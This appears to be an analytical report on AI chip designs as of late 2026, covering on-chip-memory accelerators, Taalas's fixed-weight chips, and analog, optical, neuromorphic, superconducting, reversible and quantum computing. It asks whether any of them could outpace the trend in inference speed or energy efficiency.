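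Cerebras, an American company, gets enough SRAM by making one large chip from each wafer instead of cutting it into dies. Its WSE-3 chip, sold in a system called the CS-3, is a single square of silicon with 44 gigabytes of memory and 900,000 small cores. It is 57 times the size of an H100 (Willison, 2024, *Cerebras Inference*). At 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, a chip that size would have about 46 flaws and practically no chance of being perfect. Cerebras therefore includes spare cores and routes data around the broken ones. Each core covers only about a twentieth of a square millimetre, so a flaw wastes very little silicon.

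Groq, another American company, used ordinary-sized chips with 0.23 gigabytes of SRAM each and spread a model over many of them. Its compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions, schedules every data transfer in advance, so the chips need little circuitry to manage those transfers.

*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the best independent comparison. Researchers from Harvard and Meta ran Llama 3.1 8B for a small number of users and measured the time per token. The table converts these times into speeds.

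| System | Bandwidth per chip, H100 = 1 | Measured speed, H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-3 | 6,300 | 4.4 |
| Groq | 24 | 3.3 |
| SambaNova SN-40 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

SambaNova, a third start-up, arranges its chip so that data flows directly from one step of the model to the next. The researchers measured Groq and SambaNova through the companies' online services, which can use many chips to run one model, so the results are not a comparison of single chips.

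Cerebras's chip has thousands of times the H100's memory bandwidth but is only about four times as fast. A language model's layers run in order, and Cerebras puts each layer on its own part of the wafer, so with only one user, most of the wafer is idle at any moment. Data also takes time to travel between layers. Once memory is no longer the main limit, these smaller delays dominate, and more bandwidth would help very little.

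#### The price in silicon, power and software

On-chip memory uses a lot of silicon. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory on 23 of Cerebras's wafers. Four Rubin packages could hold the same model in HBM, and their eight large dies take up about an eighth of one wafer. The 23 wafers could also do much more arithmetic, but their owner would need a great many customers to keep them busy.

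These chips don't do more arithmetic per square millimetre of silicon than Nvidia's H100 either. Golden and colleagues find that the CS-3 does about as much, but they use the makers' peak figures, which assume that the chips can skip multiplications by zero. Cerebras's figure seems to assume far more skipping than Nvidia's. Based on its core count and clock speed, the CS-3 probably does about 16 quadrillion ordinary 16-bit operations a second, which is 16 times the H100's speed from 57 times the silicon. Golden and colleagues put Groq's arithmetic per square millimetre at 11% of the H100's. Without Nvidia's allowance for skipping, it would be about 21%, and part of the remaining difference comes from Groq's much older manufacturing process.

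A CS-3 uses 80% of its maximum power when idle, compared with 20% for the GPUs. Golden and colleagues calculate that it must be working 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. They also find that its advantage shrinks as the number of simultaneous users grows. With large batches, GPUs, TPUs and SambaNova's chips offer better combinations of speed and energy use.

Groq's difficulties were greater with large models. The platforms in the study needed between 2 and 576 chips to hold a 70-billion-weight version of Llama, and Groq's chips have by far the least memory. Groq would have one of the best combinations of speed and energy for writing text with this model if communication between chips took no time, but it loses that position once the researchers include communication. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half of coordination,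 and only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked.

#### What customers were buying by late 2026

Both designs have found large customers. Cerebras now runs models for OpenAI, which initially agreed to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems. That is an eighth of the 6 gigawatts of GPUs that OpenAI committed to buy from AMD. Kwon (2026) reports in a Korean news article, *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*, that AMD formed a partnership with Cerebras in July 2026 and planned to include Cerebras chips in AMD systems within the year.

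Nvidia reportedly paid about $20 billion for Groq's technology in December 2025. In March 2026 it presented the Groq 3, made by Samsung, and planned to sell it in racks alongside its Rubin GPUs from the second half of the year. The GPUs handle the work that needs a large memory, and the Groq chips speed up token generation.

The bandwidth advantage of on-chip memory (SRAM) over HBM is shrinking. Groq's earlier chip moved 80 terabytes a second, 24 times as much as the H100. The Groq 3 moves 150, only seven times as much as Rubin. HBM makers add layers and speed up the wires, while SRAM has almost stopped getting smaller with new processes. When Cerebras moved from a 7-nanometre to a 5-nanometre process, its on-chip memory grew only from 40 to 44 gigabytes.

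Better software also makes ordinary GPUs faster for single users. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, a program that combines all the steps of generating a token into one job, so the GPU doesn't pause between them. On one server of Nvidia B200 chips, it reached 500 tokens a second per user with a 744-billion-weight model, roughly a threefold speedup. Golden and colleagues measured a similar lead, 3.3-fold, for Groq over the H100.

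### Chips for one kind of model

Etched, a California start-up, took specialisation further with a chip called Sohu that can run only transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The design is meant to replace the circuits that make a GPU flexible with multipliers. When it announced the chip in June 2024, Etched claimed that a server with eight of them would process 500,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the same rate as 160 H100s.

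The claim is extreme but not physically absurd. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so every chip would have to sustain nearly 9 quadrillion operations a second. That is more than four times the H100's 8-bit peak, though both chips use the same generation of manufacturing process. Each of Rubin's two dies now has an 8-bit peak of 8.75 quadrillion operations a second, so if Sohu had worked as advertised, it would have been about two years ahead of Nvidia in arithmetic per die. Etched announced the figure without an independent test, and Peake doesn't list Sohu among the designs that have reached real deployment.

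### Chips for a single model

Taalas goes further and fixes one model's weights permanently in the chip's wiring. The circuits that multiply by the weights are built around their values, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. The company's first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas says it measures 815 square millimetres, about the same as the H100, and has 53 billion transistors. That is fewer than seven transistors per weight, whereas storing even a 4-bit weight in SRAM would take 24, not counting the circuits to multiply by it.

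According to Taalas, the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. It is made on TSMC's 6-nanometre process, which is older than the H100's, so anyone judging the chip by its process would have expected it to be slow.

How much faster Taalas's chips are depends on what they are compared with. Kwon reports that Taalas says its chips can be thousands of times as fast as existing GPUs. CBINEWS says the HC1 is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 and uses a tenth of the power. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* says it is almost ten times as fast as earlier solutions, and The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* says it is eight times as fast as Cerebras. All of these figures rely on Taalas's own measurement of the HC1, and Taalas also measured the Nvidia chips.

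The 73-fold figure probably overstates the hardware's advantage. At that ratio, the H200 wrote about 230 tokens a second, which is what the roofline model would predict for a GPU reading 16-bit weights. The HC1 stores most of its weights in about 3 bits each, and Taalas has acknowledged that this lowers the quality of the answers. A GPU using 4-bit weights would fetch a quarter as much data, so it could write perhaps 900 tokens a second, and the HC1's lead would shrink to about 18-fold.

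The HC1's lead also largely disappears when the chips are compared on total output. An H200 serving hundreds of users at once has enough 16-bit arithmetic capacity to generate 62,000 tokens a second. Even at a third of that peak, it would generate more tokens in total than the HC1 does for one user, though the HC1 would probably still use much less power.

The Kaitchup gives an estimated cost of $0.0075 per million tokens on the HC1. Cerebras charged about thirteen times as much, $0.10, for the same model in February 2026, but that was a selling price, which includes overheads and any profit.

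#### The cost of being unable to change

A chip with fixed weights is useful only while people want its model. Customers can make limited changes with adapters, small sets of extra weights that the chip applies on top of the fixed ones, but larger changes require a new chip. Taalas reduces the cost of making one by changing only two of the chip's more than 100 layers for each model, and CBINEWS reports that the company can go from a model to tape-out in about two months.

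If wafers and packaging take another four months, a model will be half a year old when its chip arrives. The foundry could shorten this wait by preparing wafers in advance and adding the two special layers at the end. Even so, leading models are overtaken quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 to take the top score on Epoch AI's index of model capability. Llama 3.1 8B was nineteen months old when Taalas presented the HC1.

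The other difficulty is model size. Taalas's second chip, the HC2, is meant for models of around 20 billion weights. At 20 billion weights per chip, DeepSeek R1, an open model with 671 billion weights, would need about 34 different chips. Taalas simulated such a system and estimated that it would produce 12,000 tokens a second per user at 7.6 cents per million tokens, but the system hasn't been shown to work in hardware.

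AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 for an undisclosed price and plans to use Taalas's chips alongside GPUs. A month earlier, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that no single kind of chip suits every purpose, but that she expected GPUs to keep most of the market because they can adapt to new models. AMD sells GPUs, so she has an interest in that outcome, though the company was also spending money on the alternative.

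### Is any of this a ten-year jump?

Speed for a single user is easier to push far ahead of trend than arithmetic speed. Single-user speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which has grown by about 30% a year on Nvidia's fastest chips, while arithmetic speed per AI chip has grown by 60% a year. A jump equal to ten years of trend growth therefore takes a 14-fold gain (1.3^10) for single-user speed, compared with a 110-fold gain (1.6^10) for arithmetic speed.

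| Chip | Compared with | Gain for one user | Years of progress at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | H100 | 3.3 times | 4.6 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | H100 | 4.4 times | 5.6 |
| Taalas HC1 | Cerebras | about 8 times | 7.9 |
| Taalas HC1 | H200, 4-bit weights (estimate) | about 18 times | 11 |
| Taalas HC1 | H200, as reported | 73 times | 16 |

The HC1 does not meet AI Impacts' ten-year test, because Cerebras had already raised the record well above that of GPUs. A forecaster who followed only GPUs would have seen a jump of around ten years. Even that jump applies to only one small, old model, for which few customers would pay much extra.

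The same gain with a leading model would matter a great deal for AI agents, which write long chains of tokens one after another. An agent takes more than eight minutes to write 100,000 tokens at 200 tokens a second, but would take about six seconds at 17,000. Its other work, such as running programs and waiting for websites, wouldn't speed up, so whole tasks would gain less.

Training would benefit less than running finished models. A chip with fixed weights can't train its own model, because training changes the weights. Cerebras's chips can train models, but training processes many tokens together, so it is limited more by arithmetic, which on-chip memory doesn't speed up. The exception is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises by writing many attempts at a task. Chips that generate text faster would speed up that part of training.

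These designs could still raise total capacity quickly, because they avoid some of the shortages that limit GPU production. The HC1 and the Groq chips need no HBM, and the HC1 doesn't use the newest wafers. The plant in the earlier example makes 580,000 good dies of this size a month. If Taalas's simulation is right, those dies would make about 17,000 copies of DeepSeek R1. Each copy could in principle serve 240 people at 50 tokens a second, so a month's production could serve about 4 million people. Storing all their conversations would take memory that the chips may not have, so the real number would be lower. No new fab would be needed, so an observer watching construction sites would miss the increase.

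### The limits of specialisation

Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton argued in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that specialised chips run into diminishing returns. They used data sheets from thousands of chips to estimate how much faster each one should be because of better transistors alone, then attributed the rest to design:

gain from design = total gain ÷ gain from better transistors

The analysis covered video decoders, graphics chips, neural networks on reprogrammable chips, and Bitcoin miners. Dedicated Bitcoin chips, which repeat one fixed calculation, improved roughly 500-fold in speed per unit of area. Better transistors accounted for a factor of about 300, so design contributed less than a factor of two. Once engineers have removed everything a task doesn't need, further progress depends mostly on manufacturing.

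The same history includes a large jump. The first dedicated Bitcoin miners, in early 2013, did roughly forty times as many calculations per joule as the best GPUs, although they used a much older process. AI chips' efficiency has grown by 40% a year, and at that rate a fortyfold gain would take about eleven years. Notebookcheck sees a similar development beginning in AI and gives Taalas as its example. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's result is therefore weak evidence against a first jump from specialisation, but good evidence that a second wouldn't follow soon after.

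AI has less room for a first jump than Bitcoin had. Bitcoin miners replaced GPUs whose circuits suited the task badly, whereas AI GPUs already have Tensor Cores that do little except multiply blocks of numbers. AI GPUs are also improving quickly, which would shorten a new design's lead. Peake notes that the speed of ordinary processors grew by 52% a year in the 1980s but only 3% a year by 2018, which made specialised chips attractive because their lead would last. At 3% a year, a processor needs 78 years to make up a tenfold gap, while AI chips improving at 60% a year need five years.

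Those who expect specialisation to pay off reply that AI work is now unusually uniform and that there is an enormous amount of it. Nearly all language models are transformers, which spend most of their time multiplying grids of numbers. The market can also easily cover the cost of a special design. Even if one cost $1 billion, that would be 5% of what Nvidia earned from Vera Rubin in its first quarter on sale.

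The argument about volume is convincing, but the one about uniformity is weaker. Reuther and colleagues observe that earlier AI chips mainly multiplied one large grid of numbers by another, while generative AI more often multiplies a grid by a single row, which takes more bandwidth for each calculation. A chip built only for the older pattern would have handled the newer one poorly. Designers who specialise in transformers are betting that the workload won't change in a similar way during the two or three years it takes to build and sell a chip.

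### Gains that FLOP/s misses

Ordinary AI chips have also improved in ways that arithmetic speed doesn't capture. In November 2026, Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* introduced the Inference Performance Index ("inference" means running a finished model). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined this index with chip sales to produce Epoch AI's estimate of the world's capacity to run AI agents. By that estimate, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

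Dividing one by the other leaves a factor of 1.8 that came from memory, links and the mix of chips sold. That factor equaled about seven extra months of growth in computing power at that year's pace. If the difference continued for five years, a forecaster who used FLOP/s would underestimate the capacity to run agents 17-fold. The difference may not continue, because one year can depend heavily on a single chip generation. Much of this growth presumably came from the GPUs and TPUs that make up most sales, so the forecast could be far off even without an exotic new design.

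The gap can look far larger in a comparison of two systems. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* benchmark replays real sessions of AI agents writing software and counts how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt while keeping every agent above a set speed. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. Blackwell chips do only about 1.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as the H200, or up to four times as much if they use 4-bit numbers and the H200 uses 8-bit ones. Most of the remaining gain probably comes from linking 72 chips closely enough to share one large model.

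Ratios like this depend heavily on the required speed. A system that can barely reach the target speed can run very few agents, so a newer one appears many times better. NVIDIA also claims that Vera Rubin has up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300 when each user gets 160 tokens a second, but its more general claim over the previous generation was about tenfold. IFP, an American policy think tank, points out that an earlier claim that Blackwell was 30 times as good as the H200 at running models left out the difference in price. A forecaster should therefore hold the model, the speed per user and the price constant when checking whether a new chip is ahead of its trend.

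## Could computing on a different physical basis produce a jump?

A jump from computing on a different physical basis looks unlikely before the 2030s. Engineers have built chips that compute with electric currents, light, random noise and superconducting circuits. But as of early December 2026, no independent test appears to show one running a leading language model with less energy than the newest GPUs.

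Saving energy is the main attraction of nearly all these devices. AI chips' work per watt has been growing by about 40% a year, so ten years of progress would be a 29-fold gain (1.4^10). Developers often claim gains of 100-fold to 10,000-fold, but their figures usually apply to one part of the machine, a small test problem or a chip that nobody has built.

### Why a hundredfold saving can shrink to threefold

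Besides multiplying numbers, a processor has to store them and move them around. If it computes with currents or light, it also has to convert them to and from bits. Suppose a digital chip uses 100 units of energy on a task, 70 of them for multiplication. An analog array multiplies 100 times more cheaply, and its converters and data movement together use 30 units. The total falls to

70 ÷ 100 + 30 = 30.7 units

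so the whole system is 100 ÷ 30.7 = 3.3 times as efficient. Making the multiplications free would hardly help, because the other 30 units would remain. To reach 29-fold, designers would have to cut those 30 units to fewer than three.

The example may overstate the gain. *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year research plan (Chen, Cong et al., 2026), says that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it. If so, a new device that used no energy for arithmetic would less than double a system's energy efficiency, unless it also moved less data.

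### Analog computing inside memory

Analog in-memory computing reduces data movement. Each memory cell stores a weight as its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. An input voltage drives a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from all the cells on a shared wire add up. So the array multiplies a grid of weights by a list of inputs in one step, without fetching the weights.

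A converter then has to measure each total and turn it into bits, which uses up much of the saving. *SMART-AIMC* (Chen, Stouraiti and Verma, 2026) explains that when a wire adds up h independent products, the largest possible total grows in proportion to h, but the typical spread grows only with √h. With 1,024 products, the totals mostly fall within about 1/32 of the converter's range, so five bits of its resolution (2^5 = 32) cover values that almost never occur. In the model that *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses for optical chips, each extra bit doubles a converter's energy use, so five extra bits would multiply it by 32. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) also finds that converters dominate the energy use of analog arrays.

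#### Flash memory that multiplies

The best recent demonstration comes from IBM and the memory maker Micron. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) bonded a 14-nanometre logic die to flash memory. The chip holds about 5 million weights per square millimetre, some 70 times the density of an analog chip that IBM published in 2023. Llama 3.1 8B would take up about 1,600 square millimetres at the new density, or two dies the size of an H100, compared with more than one and a half wafers at the density of the 2023 chip.

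The IBM–Micron analog chip performs 4.2 trillion operations per second per watt, with weights accurate to between 3 and 4 bits. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 2.8 trillion with 8-bit numbers, but its newest GPU, Rubin, performs roughly 8 to 10 trillion at 8 bits and 15 to 19 trillion at 4 bits. The analog chip is therefore less efficient than Rubin, although its logic uses a much older process and could improve.

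An analog chip would compare much better when serving a single user. An H100 running Llama 3.1 8B for one user does only about 0.005 trillion useful operations per second per watt. An analog chip with the weights already in place could in principle be hundreds of times as efficient, but the GPU would make up most of the difference by batching requests from many users. Taalas's digital HC1 fits twice as many weights per square millimetre, but they can't be changed.

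Narayanan and colleagues tested their chip on an image-recognition network with 11 million weights, about 1/700 as many as Llama 3.1 8B. On the chip, the network sorted pictures into ten categories with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 96.4% in software. With 100 categories, accuracy fell to 76.6%, compared with 79.8% in software. The chip only multiplied by the weights, and ordinary software did everything else. To run a language model, engineers still have to connect many arrays, bond the parts reliably in volume and handle attention, which requires multiplying numbers that change with every token.

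#### A thousandfold claim from Peking University

In October 2025 Peking University announced an analog chip that, with future improvements, could be 1,000 times as fast as an H100. The chip inverts matrices, which means working backwards from the result of a multiplication to its inputs. Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* describes the chip's use in wireless networks with many antennas. Neural networks seldom need to invert matrices.

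The underlying paper, *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is still a real advance in precision. Its method starts with a rough analog answer and corrects it repeatedly. According to a Chinese account on NetEase, the team reached 24-bit precision on grids of 16 by 16 numbers, while the thousandfold figure applies to grids of 128 by 128. Small grids leave most of a GPU idle, so the ratio wouldn't carry over to large AI models.

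#### Versions that existing plants can make

Some analog designs need no new materials. Chen, Stouraiti and Verma's approach adds up charge on metal capacitors that ordinary chip processes already produce. They estimate that it would be about seven times as efficient as 8-bit digital hardware at multiplying by a model's weights. This figure is modelled and covers only that part of the computation, and two of the three researchers work at EnCharge AI, which develops such chips. Compared with 4-bit digital hardware, which uses roughly half as much energy as 8-bit, the approach would be about 3.5 times as efficient.

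Analog chips are already on sale for small devices. Reuther and colleagues list five, from AIStorm, Aspinity and Mythic, and no optical ones.

Memory makers have taken a less radical approach, putting digital circuits beside the cells of ordinary memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, reports that the circuits in Samsung's version can access 4.9 terabytes of data a second, four times what the same memory can send to an outside processor. The circuits take up space that could have held data and can do only limited arithmetic, so the review predicts that they will work alongside GPUs.

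### Computing with light

An optical processor can represent one number by the brightness of a beam and another by how much light a modulator lets through. A beam at 0.5 that passes through a modulator set to 0.4 comes out at 0.2, the product. A detector then adds up the light from many beams. One advantage is that different colours can share a path without disturbing one another, so light can carry many signals at once. Another is that light doesn't slow down over long paths the way electrical signals do in long thin wires, though Zhu and colleagues point out that light in these chips travels no faster than signals in good electrical lines.

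Multiplying with light takes very little energy, but making the light, setting the modulators and reading the detectors take much more. In the image-recognition design described in *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026), the converters used more energy than anything else, even though light did most of the computing.

#### The best hardware so far

Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes the most complete optical processor with published measurements. In 2025 the processor ran ResNet, an image-recognition network, and BERT, an older language model, almost as accurately as 32-bit digital hardware, without retraining. It performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 trillion per watt. The H100, released in 2022, does 1.4 trillion per watt and is fifteen times as fast.

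The optical parts also take up far more space. According to Physics World, each of the processor's four optical cores measures 14 by 25 millimetres. That makes about 1,400 square millimetres in total, so an H100 does some 26 times as much 16-bit arithmetic in the same area. Light's wavelength prevents engineers from shrinking optical parts to the size of transistors.

Microsoft's machine is much smaller but has a more ambitious target. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer that sends light and analog electrical signals round a loop until they settle on an answer, which avoids converting to bits at every step. Kalinin and colleagues project 500 trillion operations per watt, over 100 times as many as a GPU. The machine they built has 16 light sources and 256 weights, or 4,096 if it works through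 them in batches. The signals could settle in 180 nanoseconds, but the team sampled them for 6,400 nanoseconds to reduce noise. The method also suits networks that repeat one step until the result stops changing, which most current language models don't do.

| Device | Number format | Trillion operations per second per watt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | 2.8 | maker's peak, whole chip |
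| Nvidia Rubin | 8-bit | 8–10 | maker's peak, reported power |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4-bit | 15–19 | maker's peak, reported power |
| IBM–Micron flash chip | 3- to 4-bit weights, 8-bit inputs | 4.2 | measured, arrays and converters |
| Lightmatter's optical processor | 16-bit, shared scale factors | 0.8 | measured, processor |
| Microsoft's optical computer | 8-bit | 500 | projection |

#### Projections and press releases

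Projections for optical chips often assume that every part can work at once. In *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores*, Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues (2026) discuss a design with a projected speed of 262 trillion operations a second. The experiment behind that projection used only one pair of modulators, switched from path to path. When they modelled the lasers, amplifiers, noise and converters together, their best 4-bit design reached 1.4 trillion operations per watt, less than a tenth of Rubin's rating. More colours of light and faster signals hardly helped. Better amplifiers and less light lost between components would help most.

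Zhu and colleagues are more optimistic. They simulated three kinds of optical chip, with memory and converters included, and found one more efficient than Nvidia's B200. That design came from an earlier paper by Zhu and others, so the comparison isn't independent. A second kind couldn't run attention, because working out the settings for a grid of just 12 by 12 numbers takes about 1.5 milliseconds.

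Companies have begun to demonstrate language models running on optical hardware. Lumai, a British firm, uses light for prefill, the stage in which a model processes its prompt, and ordinary chips to generate the answer. Prefill is a sensible use of optical hardware because it is limited more by arithmetic than by memory. Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, a November 2026 press release, claims that this combination is at least 16 times as efficient as silicon alone. If the ordinary chips are no more efficient than before, the claim can be true only when generating the answer used at most 1/16 of the total energy on the silicon-only system. That might be the case for a long document with a one-line answer, but probably not for an AI agent that generates thousands of tokens. ARIA, a British government research agency, plans to test the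 servers in a commercial data center.

Q.ANT, a German company, paired its optical chip with an AMD GPU in November 2026 to run a language model. According to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, the chip ran a Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into frequencies, in place of an attention layer. Developers would therefore have to change their models to benefit. Q.ANT plans to sell complete systems in the second half of 2027.

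Headlines can also make optical communication sound like optical computing. Zhang (2026), in *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough*, reports on a system that uses light to link ordinary electronic chips. Such links may well be the larger business. Lightmatter now concentrates on them, and the 2026 review of AI hardware describes the same shift at other optical companies. The review also notes that no practical optical memory exists, so even a perfect optical multiplier would still have to wait for weights from electronic memory.

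### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way nerve cells communicate. Each artificial neuron sends nothing until its inputs add up to a threshold, then sends a short pulse called a spike. The chip saves energy because inactive neurons do almost no computation, and because each neuron's weights are stored beside it and travel only a short distance.

Intel's Loihi 2 neuromorphic chip has room for 120 million connections, and Intel's Hala Point system combines 1,152 of these chips. If each connection held one weight, 67 chips could store Llama 3.1 8B. Size is less of an obstacle than training a spiking network to work as well as an ordinary one. The review describes SpikeGPT, a spiking language model with up to 216 million weights and an estimated fivefold energy saving. It concludes that no current neuromorphic chip can run a leading model.

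In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a 370-million-weight language model to Loihi 2, which required replacing the usual matrix multiplications with simpler operations. In early results, it ran up to three times as fast as a comparable model on a small GPU and used half the energy. Small GPUs, however, are far less efficient than data-center GPUs at serving many users. The near-term use is in battery-powered devices that run small models.

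### Chips that compute with noise

A probabilistic, or thermodynamic, chip uses the random electrical fluctuations that designers of ordinary chips try to suppress. Each basic unit flips between 0 and 1, with odds that depend on the neighbouring units. After many flips, the network produces a random sample from a probability distribution it has learned, such as a plausible picture. An ordinary chip has to calculate the odds and generate random numbers in separate steps.

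The boldest estimate came in October 2025 from the start-up Extropic, whose researchers calculated that their design could generate small pictures of clothing with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU uses. They based the estimate on simulations and measurements of small circuits, and their model works quite differently from those that GPUs usually run. Another start-up, Normal Computing, announced in August 2025 that it had taped out a thermodynamic chip for solving equations and drawing random samples.

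These chips would save little in today's language models. Llama 3.1 8B does about 16 billion operations for each token and then makes one random choice among roughly 128,000 possible tokens, so eliminating the work of that choice would save almost nothing. The chips would matter greatly only if developers found a model built around random sampling that was as good as today's language models, which nobody has shown at large scale. The circuits use ordinary transistors, so existing fabs could make them fairly soon after such a discovery.

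### Superconducting logic

Superconductors carry current without resistance at very low temperatures. Their equivalent of a transistor is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a thin barrier, which can switch in a few trillionths of a second. Switching once takes around 2 × 10^−19 joules, hundreds of times less than typical transistor logic uses when wiring is included.

Cooling uses up much of this advantage. Niobium circuits usually work at about 4 kelvin. Removing one watt of heat at that temperature requires at least 70 watts of power, by the laws of thermodynamics, and real refrigerators need several hundred. If the refrigerator used 500 watts for each watt removed, a circuit that was 500 times as efficient before counting refrigeration would only break even.

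Researchers at Yokohama National University built a simple 4-bit processor with more than 20,000 junctions, compared with 336 billion transistors in Rubin. In 2021 they estimated that its logic would be about 80 times as energy-efficient as ordinary chips, counting the energy used for cooling. Snowcap Compute, an American start-up, said in 2025 that its planned chips would do 25 times as much work per watt as the best existing ones, including cooling, and that it hoped to have a first basic chip by the end of 2026. To compete on AI, superconducting systems still need dense cold memory, or a cheap way to bring in data from warm memory without bringing in heat.

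### Reversible computing

An ordinary circuit charges a wire to represent a 1 and later discharges it, losing the energy as heat. A reversible circuit changes the voltage gradually and returns most of the energy to the power supply. Because it also keeps enough information to run each step backwards, it can in principle use less energy than the Landauer bound for erasing bits.

If C is the wire's capacitance, V the voltage and R the resistance, an ordinary circuit loses half of C × V² each time it charges the wire. When the change takes a time T, much longer than R × C, the loss is about

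C × V² × (R × C ÷ T)

When T is 20 × R × C, the loss is a tenth of the ordinary loss. Cutting it tenfold again requires running the circuit ten times more slowly, so a company would need ten times as much silicon to do the same work in the same time. Leakage also continues throughout the slower step.

In 2025 Vaire Computing, a British start-up, tested a 22-nanometre reversible chip and reported a net energy saving of about 30% in an adder. It has suggested that efficiency could improve 4,000-fold, but over 10 to 15 years. Reversible chips can use standard transistors, so the main challenges are developing efficient power supplies that recover the energy and software tools for designing large circuits. The chips would suit buyers short of electricity better than those short of wafers.

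### Quantum computing

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. The state of n qubits is described by 2^n numbers called amplitudes, one for each possible string of n bits. A measurement returns just one of those strings, so the machine can't simply try every answer and print the best. A quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other.

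Researchers have found quantum algorithms that need far fewer steps than ordinary methods for certain problems. Shor's algorithm factors large numbers exponentially faster than any known ordinary method, by finding a repeating pattern that reveals the factors. Quantum computers should also be good at simulating molecules, which follow the laws of quantum mechanics too. Grover's algorithm offers a smaller gain for unstructured search, cutting the number of steps to roughly the square root.

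Neural-network arithmetic has no known pattern of this kind. Multiplying by a grid of a million unrelated weights uses every weight, so just loading them takes a million steps. Some quantum algorithms handle large grids of numbers very quickly, but they need the data to be in quantum form already. They also leave the answer in quantum form, and reading all of it means running the algorithm many times.

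*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) considers a hypothetical future quantum computer with 10,000 error-corrected qubits and assumes it can take in a billion bits a second. At that rate, loading the weights of Llama 3.1 8B once would take more than two minutes, while an H100 reads them from memory in about five milliseconds.

Square-root speedups aren't enough to close such a gap. Searching a trillion possibilities with Grover's algorithm takes about 785,000 steps. If each step takes 10 milliseconds, the search lasts over two hours, while an ordinary processor that checks a trillion possibilities a second would finish in at most one second.

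Quantum hardware is improving quickly. In December 2024 Google showed that adding qubits to its error-correction scheme reduced errors, as theory had predicted. In October 2025 it reported running a physics calculation 13,000 times as fast as a leading supercomputer. Quantinuum launched a 98-qubit machine the following month and demonstrated 48 error-corrected qubits on it. IBM plans a machine for 2029 with 200 error-corrected qubits that can perform 100 million operations in one run. An H100 does that many ordinary operations in a tenth of a microsecond, so IBM's machine would be useful only for problems where a quantum operation accomplishes far more than an ordinary one.

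### Replacing the transistor itself

A new kind of switch could also replace the transistor in otherwise ordinary digital chips. In *Benchmarking of Beyond-CMOS Exploratory Devices for Logic Integrated Circuits* (2015), Dmitri Nikonov and Ian Young of Intel compared many proposed devices, some of which store information in a material's magnetism or electrical polarisation. They estimated the size, delay and energy of the same circuits, including a 32-bit adder, built from each device.

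None of the proposed devices was clearly better than the ordinary transistor on every measure. Tunnelling transistors were the leading low-power option. Electrons tunnel into their channel, so they can switch at a lower voltage than ordinary transistors, which need at least 60 millivolts at room temperature for each tenfold change in current. Magnetic devices keep their state without power but switch slowly. These comparisons were calculated for idealised devices, and real tunnelling transistors have generally carried too little current.

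Chenyun Pan and Azad Naeemi of Georgia Tech extended the comparison in 2017. They found that magnetic devices could beat ordinary transistors in a type of neural network whose cells communicate only with their neighbours. A device can therefore be poor at conventional logic and still suit a specialised AI circuit. In 2019, a team that included Nikonov and Young proposed a magnetic device that might use 10 to 30 times less energy per switch than a transistor.

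Wires would limit the benefit of any new switch. Lightmatter estimates that replacing silicon transistors with carbon nanotubes would at most double the efficiency of computation, because charging the wires takes about half the energy. Lightmatter was promoting a rival technology, but its arithmetic is sound if the wires' share of the energy is right. A switch that worked at a much lower voltage would do better, since it would save energy in the wires too.

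Working processors made from new materials still have very few transistors. In 2025 researchers at Fudan University reported a processor with transistors made from molybdenum disulphide, a material that forms sheets three atoms thick. It has 5,900 transistors, and Rubin has about 57 million times as many.

### New ways to print chips

A new lithography machine could lower the cost of chips or speed up their manufacture without changing how they compute. Substrate, an American start-up, announced in October 2025 that it was developing lithography with X-rays from a particle accelerator. It planned to start production in 2028 and hoped to cut the cost of an advanced wafer from a projected $100,000 to about $10,000. Another American start-up, xLight, is working on an accelerator that would supply EUV light to machines like ASML's. In December 2025, the US government agreed to invest up to $150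 million in xLight.

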